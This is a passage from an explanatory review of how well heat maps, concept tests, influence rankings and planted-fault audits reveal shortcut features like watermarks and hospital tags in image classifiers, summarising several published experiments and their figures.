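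The horse tag was a single case, so its discovery doesn't show how often heat maps miss a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2021 with the bird pictures and randomised labels described earlier. They tried input gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The last two work by altering the image. LIME hides groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, while SHAP estimates each feature's average effect when features are added in different orders.

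For each map, they calculated the share of the total attribution that fell in the area where the planted feature could appear. This share should have been close to 100%, because the random labels had forced the networks to use that area. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

The 100% standard is harsh because Zhou and colleagues added up absolute values, so small random contributions from the rest of the image could not cancel out. But they also tracked the networks during training, when reliance on the planted feature must grow as accuracy rises. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a clear increase in the feature's share of attribution. They recommend a "dry run", in which developers first try their chosen tool on a model they know uses a certain feature.

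These maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Google PAIR found the same with a classifier trained on images of cats and dogs, with a watermark on half of the cat images. The classifier misclassified many unmarked cats as dogs, but very few maps highlighted the corner where the watermark was missing. Another Google PAIR model used the animal's colour, and its maps highlighted the face and body, which could wrongly reassure a developer.

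### The same mark in three roles

A dry run checks whether a map highlights a feature that the network uses, but not whether it would also highlight one that the network doesn't use. Clark and colleagues tested both with the cats and dogs from the first section, using the networks trained on the 80/20, balanced and unmarked pictures. The table gives their AUROC scores on all three kinds of test data.

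| Training images | 80/20 test | Balanced test | Unmarked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each marked | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None marked | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Only the 80/20 networks learned to treat the watermark as a sign of "dog". Clark and colleagues considered four reasons why a heat map might highlight the watermark, and acknowledged that several of them might be right, or none.

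| Possible cause | When the watermark should receive high importance |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the class | In the 80/20 networks |
| It is a suppressor | In the balanced networks, and probably the 80/20 networks |
| It is new to the network | In the networks trained without watermarks |
| It is salient, meaning that it stands out | In all networks, whenever the image contains it |

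A *suppressor* is a feature that is unrelated to the class but helps a model remove interference from a feature that is related to it. Suppose that one area of an image has brightness 3 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and that a watermark adds 2 to it in half of the pictures of each. A brightness of 3 could then mean an unmarked dog or a marked cat. A second area contains only the watermark, so its brightness is 2 when the mark is present and 0 when it is absent. Subtracting the second brightness from the first always gives 3 for a dog and 1 for a cat. The best model therefore gives the two areas equally large weights, although the second area alone can't distinguish dogs from cats.

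An attribution map for this model would highlight the second area, which a developer could easily mistake for a shortcut. Forcing the model to ignore that area would make the model worse. In the experiment, a network could use a suppressor this way where the watermark overlaps the animal.

### What the maps highlighted

Clark and colleagues made maps with Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ and two further methods. *Gradient SHAP* averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image, and *Deconvolution* passes the class score back through the network while keeping only positive signals. They measured the relative importance of the watermark as

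relative importance = average importance of the watermark's pixels ÷ average importance of all pixels

A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels are no more important than others. The watermark covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so a value of 2 means it received about 24% of the total importance.

The table gives averages for pictures of dogs. The last three columns are for the same marked pictures and differ only in how the networks were trained.

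| Method | Unmarked pictures, 80/20 networks | Marked pictures, 80/20 networks | Marked pictures, balanced networks | Marked pictures, networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.11 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

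Every heat-map method highlighted the watermark in every set of networks. The watermark's relative importance was only slightly higher in the networks that had learned it as a sign of "dog" than in the balanced ones, and it was highest in the networks that had never seen it. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.58.

The researchers summarised this with R², the share of the variation in relative importance that a factor accounts for. Across all three sets of networks, the watermark's presence in the test image accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. The abstract compares this with the 2% to 3% accounted for by whether the watermark had been a class cue, but that figure comes from only the 80/20 and balanced networks. In those two sets, the watermark's presence accounted for 61% to 70%, so the contrast is larger when the same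 networks are compared. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

The figure of 2% to 3% understates how informative the maps are, because it includes unmarked pictures, where all the values are close to 1 and the training can make little difference. For marked dogs alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the type of training accounts for roughly 10% to 30% of the variation. This still isn't enough to judge a single map. With LRP-αβ, a cut-off halfway between the averages for the 80/20 and balanced networks would put about 70% of the marked dog pictures on the correct side, compared with 50% by guessing. That estimate uses each picture's average value over five networks, so a map from one network would probably do worse.

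### Changing the brightness

The watermark was bright and sharp-edged. To find out which property mattered, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the lightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed just as well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, as did Integrated Gradients for the 80/20 and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more.

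The reversal comes partly from how these methods work. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by a pixel's distance from the baseline, and LRP-ε multiplies weights by pixel values. A light pixel with a value of 0.9 becomes 0.1 on the inverted scale, so its contribution shrinks unless the weights change to compensate. Inverting the scale also changes a baseline of zero from a black image to a white one. The two maps therefore compare the picture with different baselines, neither of which is the correct one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many apparent failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind.

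The second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the training data that contained the shortcut, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. The networks relied heavily on brightness. Their AUROC was 0.968 on data with the same shortcut and 0.643 when brightness no longer depended on the class. Dark and light pictures were equally informative, so a heat map that reflected what the networks had learned should have given brightness extra importance in both.

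Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in light pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had trained on. The fifth, deconvolution, gave extra importance to both dark and light pictures, and only for the networks that had learned the shortcut, which is the desired result. But deconvolution had failed with the watermark, so a method that passes one planted-mark test may fail another.

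### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps depend much more on salience than on what the network has learned, though they do not rule out a smaller role for class information or novelty. Three of the four researchers had already co-written *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), which calls explainable AI in its current form "unfit to provide quality control for ML". *XAI-TRIS*, an earlier benchmark by Clark et al. (2024), also found that popular methods often did no better than edge detection. The new experiment tests the horse-tag story much more directly, but several of its design choices favour salience.

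Most importantly, the researchers took the absolute value of every attribution and did not compute the maps for a particular class. A network that has learned "watermark means dog" should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog". In a balanced network, the watermark's positive and negative contributions might roughly cancel. Taking absolute values discards this difference. If four pixels contribute +3, −3, +3 and −3, their average absolute value is 3, although together they have no effect on the score.

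The high values for networks that had never seen a watermark can also be interpreted differently. The watermark disturbed these networks, so a map that highlights it may be correctly showing that it affects the output. Clark and colleagues count such a map as misleading because the watermark carried no information about the class in training. That standard is right for someone searching for shortcuts, but methods that divide up a network's output were not designed to meet it.

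The watermark was also conspicuous, with a maximum opacity of 80%. A faint mark has little salience, so the more likely error is that the map misses it, as happened with Müller and colleagues' hue mark. The 80/20 networks also still used the animal a good deal, since they scored 0.863 on unmarked pictures. A network that depended entirely on the watermark might have produced more distinctive maps, although Zhou and colleagues forced their networks to depend on the planted feature and still got poor results.

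Finally, the networks were small, with three convolutional layers each, and the five methods did not include Grad-CAM. There is some evidence that Grad-CAM depends more on what a network has learned. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier by replacing its trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and measuring how similar the new maps were to the originals. Randomising the classifier layer alone lowered the correlation for Grad-CAM to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was still 0.75 after that step and fell to about 0.3 only once the randomisation reached much earlier layers. The test used just 40 images, and a map can change with the weights without being a reliable guide to shortcuts.

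The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more relevant test that used a white square in the corner of car pictures. In the network that had learned this shortcut, Grad-CAM highlighted the corner in all of the marked images and 92% of the unmarked ones. The input gradient highlighted it in 96% of the marked images and 56% of the unmarked ones. The results for marked images could arise simply because a white square stands out to any network. The unmarked images had no square, so the 92% is better evidence that the map reflects something the network learned. A check that Grad-CAM doesn't highlight that corner in other networks would strengthen this evidence.

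### Averaging over named parts

Hinns and Martens obtained more encouraging results by combining many maps. They used a segmentation model, which outlines and names parts of a picture, to find features such as eyes, mane and hooves. They ranked the parts of each image by average attribution, then averaged the ranks over all the images. Because the ranking lists parts by name, a watermark counts as the same feature wherever it appears, which avoids the problem with clustering.

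This method averages the contributions within a part before taking the absolute value, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. A part with contributions of +3, −3, +3 and −3 would score 0, whereas taking absolute values first would give 3. The method is therefore less likely to highlight a mark just because the mark produces strong but conflicting contributions.

In one experiment, researchers put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures but no horse pictures, and trained a separate network for each watermark prevalence. They then made LRP heat maps for a set of watermarked test pictures and ranked twelve parts, including the watermark.

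- From a prevalence of about 15% of zebras, the watermark stood out clearly in the table.
- Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%, where the difference between the unmarked and watermarked test sets was 3.6 percentage points.
- Above 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the difference in accuracy grew to 50 points.

All the networks received the same watermarked pictures, so the watermark was equally salient for all of them. Any change in its rank between prevalences must therefore come from the training. This is evidence that salience alone doesn't determine an averaged map, at least with this way of averaging.

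To tell a real alarm from a false one, a developer most needs to know the watermark's rank at zero prevalence, meaning in a network trained without watermarked images. Hinns and Martens plot this rank, but they mainly discuss the signal from 15% upwards and don't state the rank at zero. If the watermark already ranks third or fourth at that point, a developer with a single network couldn't tell whether a rank of 2.3 meant that the network relied on it. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without it, so a developer can't assume that it ranks low at zero prevalence.

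The heat maps were also compared with a test that was easy to beat. A network that used only the watermark scored 100% on the watermarked test set, which implies that the horse images in that set had no watermark. The researchers therefore compared results on clean and watermarked test sets, but not on one where the horses carried the watermark. As with the rare marks described earlier, adding the watermark to the horse images might have revealed the reliance at or below 15%. The segmentation model also searched for a watermark only because the researchers had put "watermark" on its list of parts.

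### The comparison a user needs

A bright patch over a mark is hard to interpret without the same map from a network that never learned to associate the mark with a class. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark that compares pairs of models and pairs of images, and found that some methods were more likely than others to rate unimportant features as important. Hinns and Martens later compared maps from models trained on photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing, where the surroundings usually indicated the activity. When they added pictures with other surroundings to the training data, along with some cropping and flipping, the importance of rock and water generally fell and that of the person rose.

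The choice of reference model can reverse the conclusion. With LRP-αβ, the relative importance for marked dogs was 1.94 in the networks that had learned the shortcut, 1.62 in the balanced networks and 2.87 in the networks trained without watermarks. Comparison with the balanced networks correctly suggests that the shortcut networks rely on the watermark, but comparison with the networks trained without watermarks suggests that they rely on it less than normal. All five methods produced this reversal. The reference model therefore needs to be trained on images in which the mark appears equally often in every class, so that the mark is present but doesn't help predict the class. The comparison should also average over many images and include several trained networks of each kind.

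To train such a reference model, the user must already know what the mark is and be able to add it to images. Someone who can do that can also calculate the spurious score without a heat map.

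## Can an auditor find a mark without knowing what to look for?

An auditor who suspects a particular mark can test whether it indicates a particular class. Without a suspected mark, the auditor has to notice something odd in the explanations for whatever images are available, and those images may not contain the mark.

Adebayo and colleagues argue that prior knowledge of the shortcut explains a conflict in earlier research. Several demonstrations had used explanations to expose shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of background snow to recognise wolves, but user studies had found that people struggled to diagnose faulty models with similar tools. In many of the successful cases, the researchers already knew or suspected what the shortcut was.

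Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. She could discover this from heat maps in two ways. She might see that the tag is bright in the heat map of a tagged X-ray, provided she asks for the map of the class that the tag indicates. Or she might notice something wrong with the heat map of an untagged X-ray.

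An auditor's chance of seeing a marked image depends on how common the mark is. If a share p of her images carry it and she inspects n of them at random, the chance that at least one has the mark is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10% and n = 50, this is 99.5%. With p = 0.2%, which can be enough for networks to learn a mark, her chance is only 18% even if she inspects 100 images.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

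Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five stages of bone age, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they marked one class (pre-puberty, for the hands) with a hospital tag ("MGH"), a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They trained five networks per condition and used the spurious score, with the thresholds given earlier, to confirm which networks were reliant on the mark and which were normal.

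They tested four kinds of heat map: input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and *guided backpropagation*. Guided backpropagation traces the class score back through the network, but at each ReLU it keeps only positive signals passing through active units.

To compare maps, they used SSIM, the measure of image similarity described earlier. Let S be the similarity of two maps, R(x) a reliant model's map of image x, N(x) a normal model's map, and x′ the same image with the mark added. The *ideal map* g highlights only the mark. The three main measures are:

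- **Known-signal detection**, S(R(x′), g). A high value means that the reliant model's map points to the mark.
- **Cause for concern**, S(R(x), N(x)). A high value means that the two models' maps of an unmarked image look alike, so the auditor has no reason to worry.
- **False alarm**, S(N(x′), R(x′)). A high value means that the normal model's map of a marked image resembles the reliant model's map, so the auditor may suspect a sound model.

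A variant of the false-alarm measure, S(N(x′), g), compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal model against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
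| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By this scale, all four methods highlight a known tag reasonably well. But the maps of normal models also highlight it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog pictures, the input gradient matched the ideal map better in the normal models (0.76) than in the reliant ones (0.71). A good score for known-signal detection is therefore not enough to confirm that a model relies on the tag. Clark and colleagues later found, similarly, that heat maps highlight a watermark whether or not the network uses it.

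### Why blur is harder to find

For the blurred background on hand X-rays, known-signal detection scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the researchers knew where the blur was. Guided backpropagation, the best method for detecting the tag, scored lowest.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Blur makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network could detect it from their differences. Suppose the evidence for blur from two neighbouring pixels, with values a and b, is

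score = 1 − (a − b)²

The gradient with respect to a is −2(a − b). At a sharp edge, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the gradient is −1.6. In a fully blurred area, where a = b, it is zero. The gradient map is therefore dark exactly where the evidence for blur is strongest. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also misses the blur, because a black area is perfectly smooth too. The baseline and the blurred area both score 1, so there is no difference to attribute to the pixels.

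Even a map that highlighted the whole background would be ambiguous, because the model could be using the blur or something the background contains. A highlighted tag is easier to interpret because it is a separate object in one place.

The figures for blur are less certain than those for the tag. Another table in the paper's appendix appears to report the same comparison between a reliant model's map and the ideal one. For the tag, its values are close to those above (0.62 to 0.92), but for the blur they are 0.49 to 0.92. If both tables measure the same thing, they support different conclusions about whether heat maps can reveal a known blur.

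### Testing a concept

*Concept activation vectors* test whether a class score responds to an idea that the auditor chooses. The method that Adebayo and colleagues used, TCAV, works as follows:

1. Collect images that contain the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and others that don't.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector v that points towards the concept.
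4. For an image of the class in question, calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to that layer's activations, and take its dot product with v.

A positive result means that moving the activations towards the concept would raise the class score. For example, if the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The TCAV score is usually the share of the class's images for which the result is positive.

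For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six anatomical regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A radiologist labelled the regions, and the researchers used 325 images per concept. They trained the linear classifier 100 times to reduce the risk that a vector would seem meaningful by chance.

TCAV scores revealed the reliance on the tag or the stripes when those marks were tested as concepts. The blur was difficult to detect even when it was tested as a concept. When only the anatomical concepts were compared, a statistical test found no significant difference between reliant and normal models for any of the marks. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but TCAV is limited in any case because it scores only the concepts that someone thought to include.

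The researchers conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heat maps. Their evidence is hard to follow, because the false-alarm test also found no significant difference between the reliant and normal models, which would be a sign of false alarms under their general definition.

A method called ACE tries to remove the need to choose concepts by cutting images into segments and testing groups of similar segments. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the segmentation step would isolate their marks. The step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

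### Ranking the training images

An auditor can also ask which training images most affected a prediction. *Influence functions* estimate how the loss on a test image x_t would change if a training image x_i counted slightly more in training:

influence = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the network's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. In a model with one weight, if the gradients for the training and test images are 2 and 3 in either order and the curvature is 6, the result is −2 × 3 ÷ 6 = −1. The negative sign means counting the training image more heavily in training would lower the loss on the test image.

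Because these estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues calculated them on a simpler linear model trained to imitate each network. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs. The ranking therefore describes a good but imperfect copy of the network being inspected.

If the auditor starts with a tagged X-ray and the model relies on the tag, more of the top-ranked training images also have the tag. With an untagged X-ray, the rankings did not significantly distinguish the reliant models from the normal ones.

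The method can even make a faulty model look better. One common check is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image, since a sound model should represent images of one class similarly. This share went up in the models that relied on the tag. All the tagged training images belong to one class, so a model that groups images by their tags will also group many of them by class.

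### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in a control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

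| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Reliant model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the model that relied on the mark. Among those who knew about possible marks, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know about the mark.

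The ratings are a little more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. On a five-point scale, uninformed participants who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4 and the reliant one a 3. These explanations seem to have made people doubt the reliant model more, but not enough to reject it. Influential images lowered both models' ratings equally, so they made participants more cautious in general. These medians are a coarse measure, but an auditor's doubt would still be useful if it led to further tests.

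### Comparing two normal models

The heat-map results support the conclusion about unknown marks less strongly. A high cause-for-concern value is meant to indicate that an auditor would notice nothing, yet three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag on hand X-rays. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, these maps are only weakly similar. At face value, they differed enough for an auditor to notice. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion.

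To interpret a value of 0.37, we need to know how similar the maps of two normal models are. If two normal models also scored 0.37, the auditor could learn nothing about the mark from the difference between reliant and normal models. If they scored 0.60, the lower value would be a warning sign. Adebayo and colleagues don't report this comparison, although they could have made it with their five normal models per task. Müller and colleagues included such a control in their study of faint marks.

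Other studies give a rough idea of the missing figure. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. The SSIM between their maps was 0.163 for input gradients, 0.227 for SmoothGrad and 0.270 for Integrated Gradients. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks on two sets of chest X-rays and found SSIMs of 0.176 and 0.270 for SmoothGrad.

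These values are all lower than 0.35. Two ordinary networks can therefore produce maps that differ more than those of Adebayo and colleagues' reliant and normal models, which supports their conclusion. The comparison is only rough, because SSIM depends on the pictures. Large dark areas around a hand, for example, could make any two maps more alike. Ye and Farnia's networks also shared no training images, which probably made their maps less similar.

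SSIM may also be a poor guide to what an auditor would notice. Ye and Farnia found a high SSIM of 0.872 for Grad-CAM because its maps consist of smooth blobs. But the 500 brightest pixels in each map had an overlap of only 0.110, or about 100 shared pixels. An auditor who looks at the brightest spots could see a large difference between two maps that SSIM rates as very similar.

A simpler reason to doubt that the engineer would find the tag from untagged images is that she has only one model, so she can't see that its maps differ from a normal model's. The user study is closer to her situation than the cause-for-concern measure is.

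The measure also assumes that the auditor has only untagged images. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the photographer's tag in horse pictures because the pictures they inspected contained it. When an auditor's images contain the mark, a map that highlights it is useful even if maps often raise false alarms, because she can edit the mark out and see whether the prediction changes.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

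Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain a lot of information about unknown marks. They replace the human auditor with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a model that relies on a mark or from a normal one.

For each type of mark, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks with different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, using images it had not seen. The *Explainer Divergence Score* is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

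The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of reliant and normal models, the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach, in bits, is

minimum loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two kinds of model produce the same explanations, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy because their classifiers were often not good enough for the loss to give a reliable estimate of D.

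They first tried the score on artificial heat maps. An "ideal" explainer highlighted the object for the normal model. For the model that relied on the mark, it highlighted the mark or the place where it should have been. A random explainer produced noise. The cause-for-concern value was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones, so it hardly distinguished perfect explanations from useless ones. The new score was 0.823 for the ideal maps and 0.512 for the random ones. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had found that two random images have an SSIM close to zero. The values probably depend on how each team scaled its maps, which is another reason to compare them with a baseline from the same experiment.

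Cardozo and colleagues then tested real explanations on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. They marked images with a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or random noise over the whole image. They used Integrated Gradients to produce heat maps, TracInCP to find influential training images, and a third method to extract concepts from the network's activations. The table gives the scores for images *without* the mark, which are the most relevant to discovery. "Marked class" means unmarked images from the class that carried the mark in training.

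| Dataset and mark | Heat maps, marked class | Heat maps, other classes | Influential images, marked class | Influential images, other classes | Concepts, marked class | Concepts, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
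| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a model that relied on the mark almost perfectly from a heat map of an unmarked image, even when the image came from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say that these maps show nothing obvious that a person could use. Much of their disagreement with Adebayo and colleagues arises because they measure whether the information is present, while Adebayo and colleagues measure whether an auditor would be likely to notice it.

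"Unknown" also has a weaker meaning here. The classifier has never seen the networks it is tested on, but it has learned from 70 other networks that rely on the same type of mark. Whoever trains it must already know the mark and be able to plant it, so an engineer who has never thought of hospital tags can't do this. A stronger test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on networks that rely on noise.

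The high scores may not reflect reliance alone. The reliant networks were trained on marked images and the normal ones on clean images, so the classifier could be detecting exposure to the mark rather than reliance on it. This could explain why it did so well on unrelated classes. A control group like Clark and colleagues' balanced networks would separate the two explanations.

### Tools that suggest what to test

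If people can confirm a mark more easily than they can discover one, a tool could help by suggesting candidates. Spectral Relevance Analysis, the heat-map clustering method described earlier, is one such tool. Delzer and Bender tested it with little data and very few images that broke the link between the shortcut and the class. They found that it struggled with complex features and with this severe imbalance.

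Another approach is to let an AI agent form and test the hypotheses. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAIA, built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It looks at the images a classifier scores most highly, proposes a feature they share, and generates or edits images to test the idea. It then predicts which new images will score high and which will score low. If the predictions are poor, it revises its hypothesis and starts again, usually finishing within two to four rounds.

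The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models covering 18 types of reliance. One example is a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach in the image. They built each model by combining an object detector with a second network that checks for the feature, so no network had learned the shortcut in training. They then used a language model to compare SAIA's descriptions with those of a competing method. For strong reliance, it rated SAIA's description closer to the truth in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

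SAIA found both features in 80% of cases when a model required them together, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. There were only five models of each kind. An auditor may miss a planted mark for the same reason. If a network can recognise a dog from either the animal or a stamp, an auditor who finds that it uses the animal may stop looking before finding the stamp.

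Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so a newer agent might form better hypotheses. But it would still have to describe a feature in words and produce images that contain it, which works better for beaches and hospital tags than for a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

A *concept bottleneck model* makes the auditor's task easier because it first scores an image on a set of concepts that people can understand, then predicts the class from those scores alone. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), people inspected these concepts and flagged the undesirable ones, and the researchers retrained the model to rely on them less. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26%.

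The participants knew that shortcuts existed and had seen the example of wolves and snow, so the study doesn't show what uninformed auditors would find. But unlike TCAV users, they didn't have to guess the shortcut, because the model's own concepts gave them a list to check. The list can include a mark only if the model represents it as a concept that people can recognise. The auditor must also decide which concepts are legitimate, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that this is difficult without knowledge of the subject. A radiologist would know that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age, but might be less sure about an unfamiliar texture in the bone.

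## How do interpretability tools perform when faults are planted to test them?

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may be too weak to reveal the fault. A *planted-fault test* helps to separate these possibilities. Researchers give a model a fault, then check whether the tool reveals it. Because they know the fault is there, they can attribute a miss to the tool.

The test needs sound models as well as faulty ones, because a tool that flags nine out of ten faulty models is of little use if it also flags eight out of ten sound ones. Researchers must also decide what counts as finding the fault. Adebayo and colleagues asked people whether they would recommend a model, so their result depends on both the tool and its users. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a numerical score instead of human judgment.

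### Scoring unusual visualisations

Denain and Steinhardt used 12 reference networks, all of them ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with the same settings but different random starts. They compared these with 24 faulty ResNet-50s. Ten of the faulty networks had *stark* faults, which usually lower ordinary accuracy, such as training on very noisy images. The other 14 had *subtle* faults that mainly affect certain images:

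- Four networks trained on images with the class number printed in the bottom right corner. The number appeared on 100%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the images.
- Six had a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the network predict a preset class.
- Three never saw any images of one particular class.
- One trained on photographs with blurred faces.

The study covered five visualisation methods. Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM appeared in earlier sections. The other two are *Guided Grad-CAM*, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, and *caricatures*, which are synthetic images that exaggerate what one layer of the network responds to in a given picture.

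For each picture, the *anomaly score* compares the suspect network's visualisation with those of the reference networks:

anomaly score = average distance from the suspect's visualisation to the reference visualisations ÷ average distance between pairs of reference visualisations

In symbols, if z is the suspect's visualisation, z_1 to z_n are the reference visualisations and d is the distance between two of them:

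A = [ (1/n) Σ_i d(z, z_i) ] ÷ [ (2/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j) ]

The distance is LPIPS, which uses the internal features of another image network and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well.

Suppose three reference networks produce maps of a picture that are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 apart, or 0.20 on average. If the suspect network's map is 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 away from theirs, its average distance is 0.30 and its score is 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5. The reference networks, each compared with the other two, score 0.875, 1.0 and 1.125. The suspect scores higher than all of them, so the method flags it as faulty. Denain and Steinhardt applied this rule to scores averaged over 50 pictures.

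A thirteenth normal network would outscore the other 12 by chance about one time in 13. Denain and Steinhardt don't report testing further normal networks, but no method flagged any of the four networks with a missing class or blurred faces, which suggests that false alarms were not common.

### Detecting the class number

Nearly all the stark faults were easy to detect, although a developer could usually have noticed them from the low accuracy. The table shows how many networks with subtle faults each method flagged.

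| Method | Class number (4 networks) | Backdoor (6) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients was the best method for finding the class number and the worst for backdoors. Caricatures detected every backdoor but only one of the class-number networks. A developer who tested a tool on only one of these faults could badly misjudge how well it finds the other.

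The 50 pictures were ordinary ImageNet images without printed numbers, so Integrated Gradients could show that all four networks were unusual without the auditor having any marked images. Adebayo and colleagues imagined an engineer with only one network, who could not have made this comparison. The auditor also can't tell from a high anomaly score that a printed number is the cause.

The result may partly reflect exposure to the numbers rather than reliance on them, as with Cardozo and colleagues' scores, since none of the reference networks had trained on numbered images. Printing numbers on every training image greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary images, but printing them on a smaller share had almost no effect. Denain and Steinhardt don't report a test with wrong numbers, so it is unclear how much the network trained with numbers on 10% of images relied on them.

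### Finding the affected images

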